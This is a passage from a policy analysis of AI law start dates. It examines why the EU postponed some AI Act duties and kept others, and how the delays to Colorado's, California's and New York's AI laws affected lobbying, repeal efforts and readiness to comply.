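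The EU has created a more direct way to enforce a company's promises. Under the omnibus, the EU's AI Office can investigate some AI systems, including those that companies build on their own general-purpose models. If a company under investigation offers commitments, the office can make them legally binding. It can fine the company for breaking them, or charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it fails to comply. The office can also reopen the case if the facts change materially. Some companies refuse to make binding promises because they can't predict the technology. The power to reopen a case partly addresses that concern, because it lets the regulator respond to new facts without letting companies release themselves from their promises.

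### Distance, cost and time to organise

How far away the deadlines were doesn't explain why the EU kept some and moved others. When the Act entered into force, the Commission's power to fine general-purpose developers and the duties for high-risk uses were both two years away. The power to fine started on time, but the EU postponed the high-risk duties. Only a small number of developers, many of them American, face these fines. The high-risk duties would have applied to far more European companies, and to many businesses that only use AI.

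Legislators can also weaken a duty after it starts. Since February 2025, the EU had required companies to ensure that staff working with AI understood it well enough. The omnibus required them only to take measures to support that understanding, partly because the original duty burdened small companies. The EU softened a duty that already affected almost every company using AI, but kept a later one that affected only a few developers. The cost of complying with a duty, and how many voters and businesses bear that cost, seems to explain this better than how far off its start date is.

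Across these laws, however, duties with longer delays did fail more often. The duties that legislators postponed or repealed before they took effect had all originally been at least 20 months away. The EU's first bans, its rules for general-purpose AI and SB 53 were all due within about a year, and all started on time. But governments give expensive duties later start dates because companies need longer to prepare. Cost could therefore explain both the long delays and the postponements and repeals.

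A fair test of whether distance makes duties harder to carry out would need a demanding duty that is due soon, but politicians seldom sign one into law. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on advanced AI, in 2024 and signed the less demanding SB 53 a year later. If leaders reject demanding duties that are due soon and accept distant ones, the enacted laws will make distance look like a bigger obstacle than it is. Such a pattern would also support the idea that distance makes a duty easier to accept.

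Colorado provides the best evidence that delay gives opponents time to organise. If its AI law had taken effect on the original date, it would have been in force for almost three months when the judge blocked enforcement, and for more than three months when Governor Polis signed the replacement. Opponents could still have sued or asked for a repeal, but companies would already have been obeying the law.

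Opponents also have more to gain from repeal before a law starts. Suppose a company must spend $10 million preparing for a law and then $2 million a year following it. Repealing the law before the company prepares would save it $20 million over the first five years, while repealing it just afterward would save only $10 million. Once prepared, the company might even want to keep the law, so that new competitors have to make the same investment. A longer delay therefore gives companies more time to fight the law while they have the most to gain from repeal.

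Supporters of a law can also use the delay to push for a stronger version. StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposal to strengthen the RAISE Act before the original takes effect. It would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors and could limit the computing power that AI companies use. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that Hochul has also said the state could require a "kill switch". The July break-in made such measures easier to argue for, so whether a delay helps or hurts a law depends partly on what happens during the delay.

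### Whether anyone used the time

The best argument for a delayed start is that a law works badly if companies and regulators aren't ready for it. Companies have to find out which of their systems it covers, test them and keep new records. Regulators have to hire staff and write guidance. A company that starts preparing before the guidance exists may have to redo the work.

In Europe, much of this preparation was late. The standards bodies had more than three years after the Commission's request, but finished none of the high-risk standards by the original start date. Some member states had not set up the authorities that would supervise companies. The delay gave unprepared companies 16 more months without rewarding those that had prepared on time. This gives companies less reason to prepare early for the new date, which makes another delay more likely. Legislators seem to have recognised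 this risk, since they told the Commission in the omnibus to have its supporting measures ready in time to avoid "further delays".

New York left much of its visible preparation until late in 2026. Its new AI oversight office announced its first full-time hire in September, about nine months after Hochul signed the law, and opened registration for developers on November 10. The attorney general announced an enforcement unit a week later, just over six weeks before the start date (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)). This timing could reflect ordinary hiring and budgeting or putting off unpleasant work, but the start date didn't change and registration opened before it.

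Companies covered by California's law needed less time because the largest developers had already written frameworks, and the law mostly required them to publish and follow them. In Europe, a company that sells a high-risk system may have to change the product. The Commission also has until September 2, 2027, to publish guidance on monitoring high-risk systems after they go on sale, which could leave companies only three months to use it before the first postponed duties begin.
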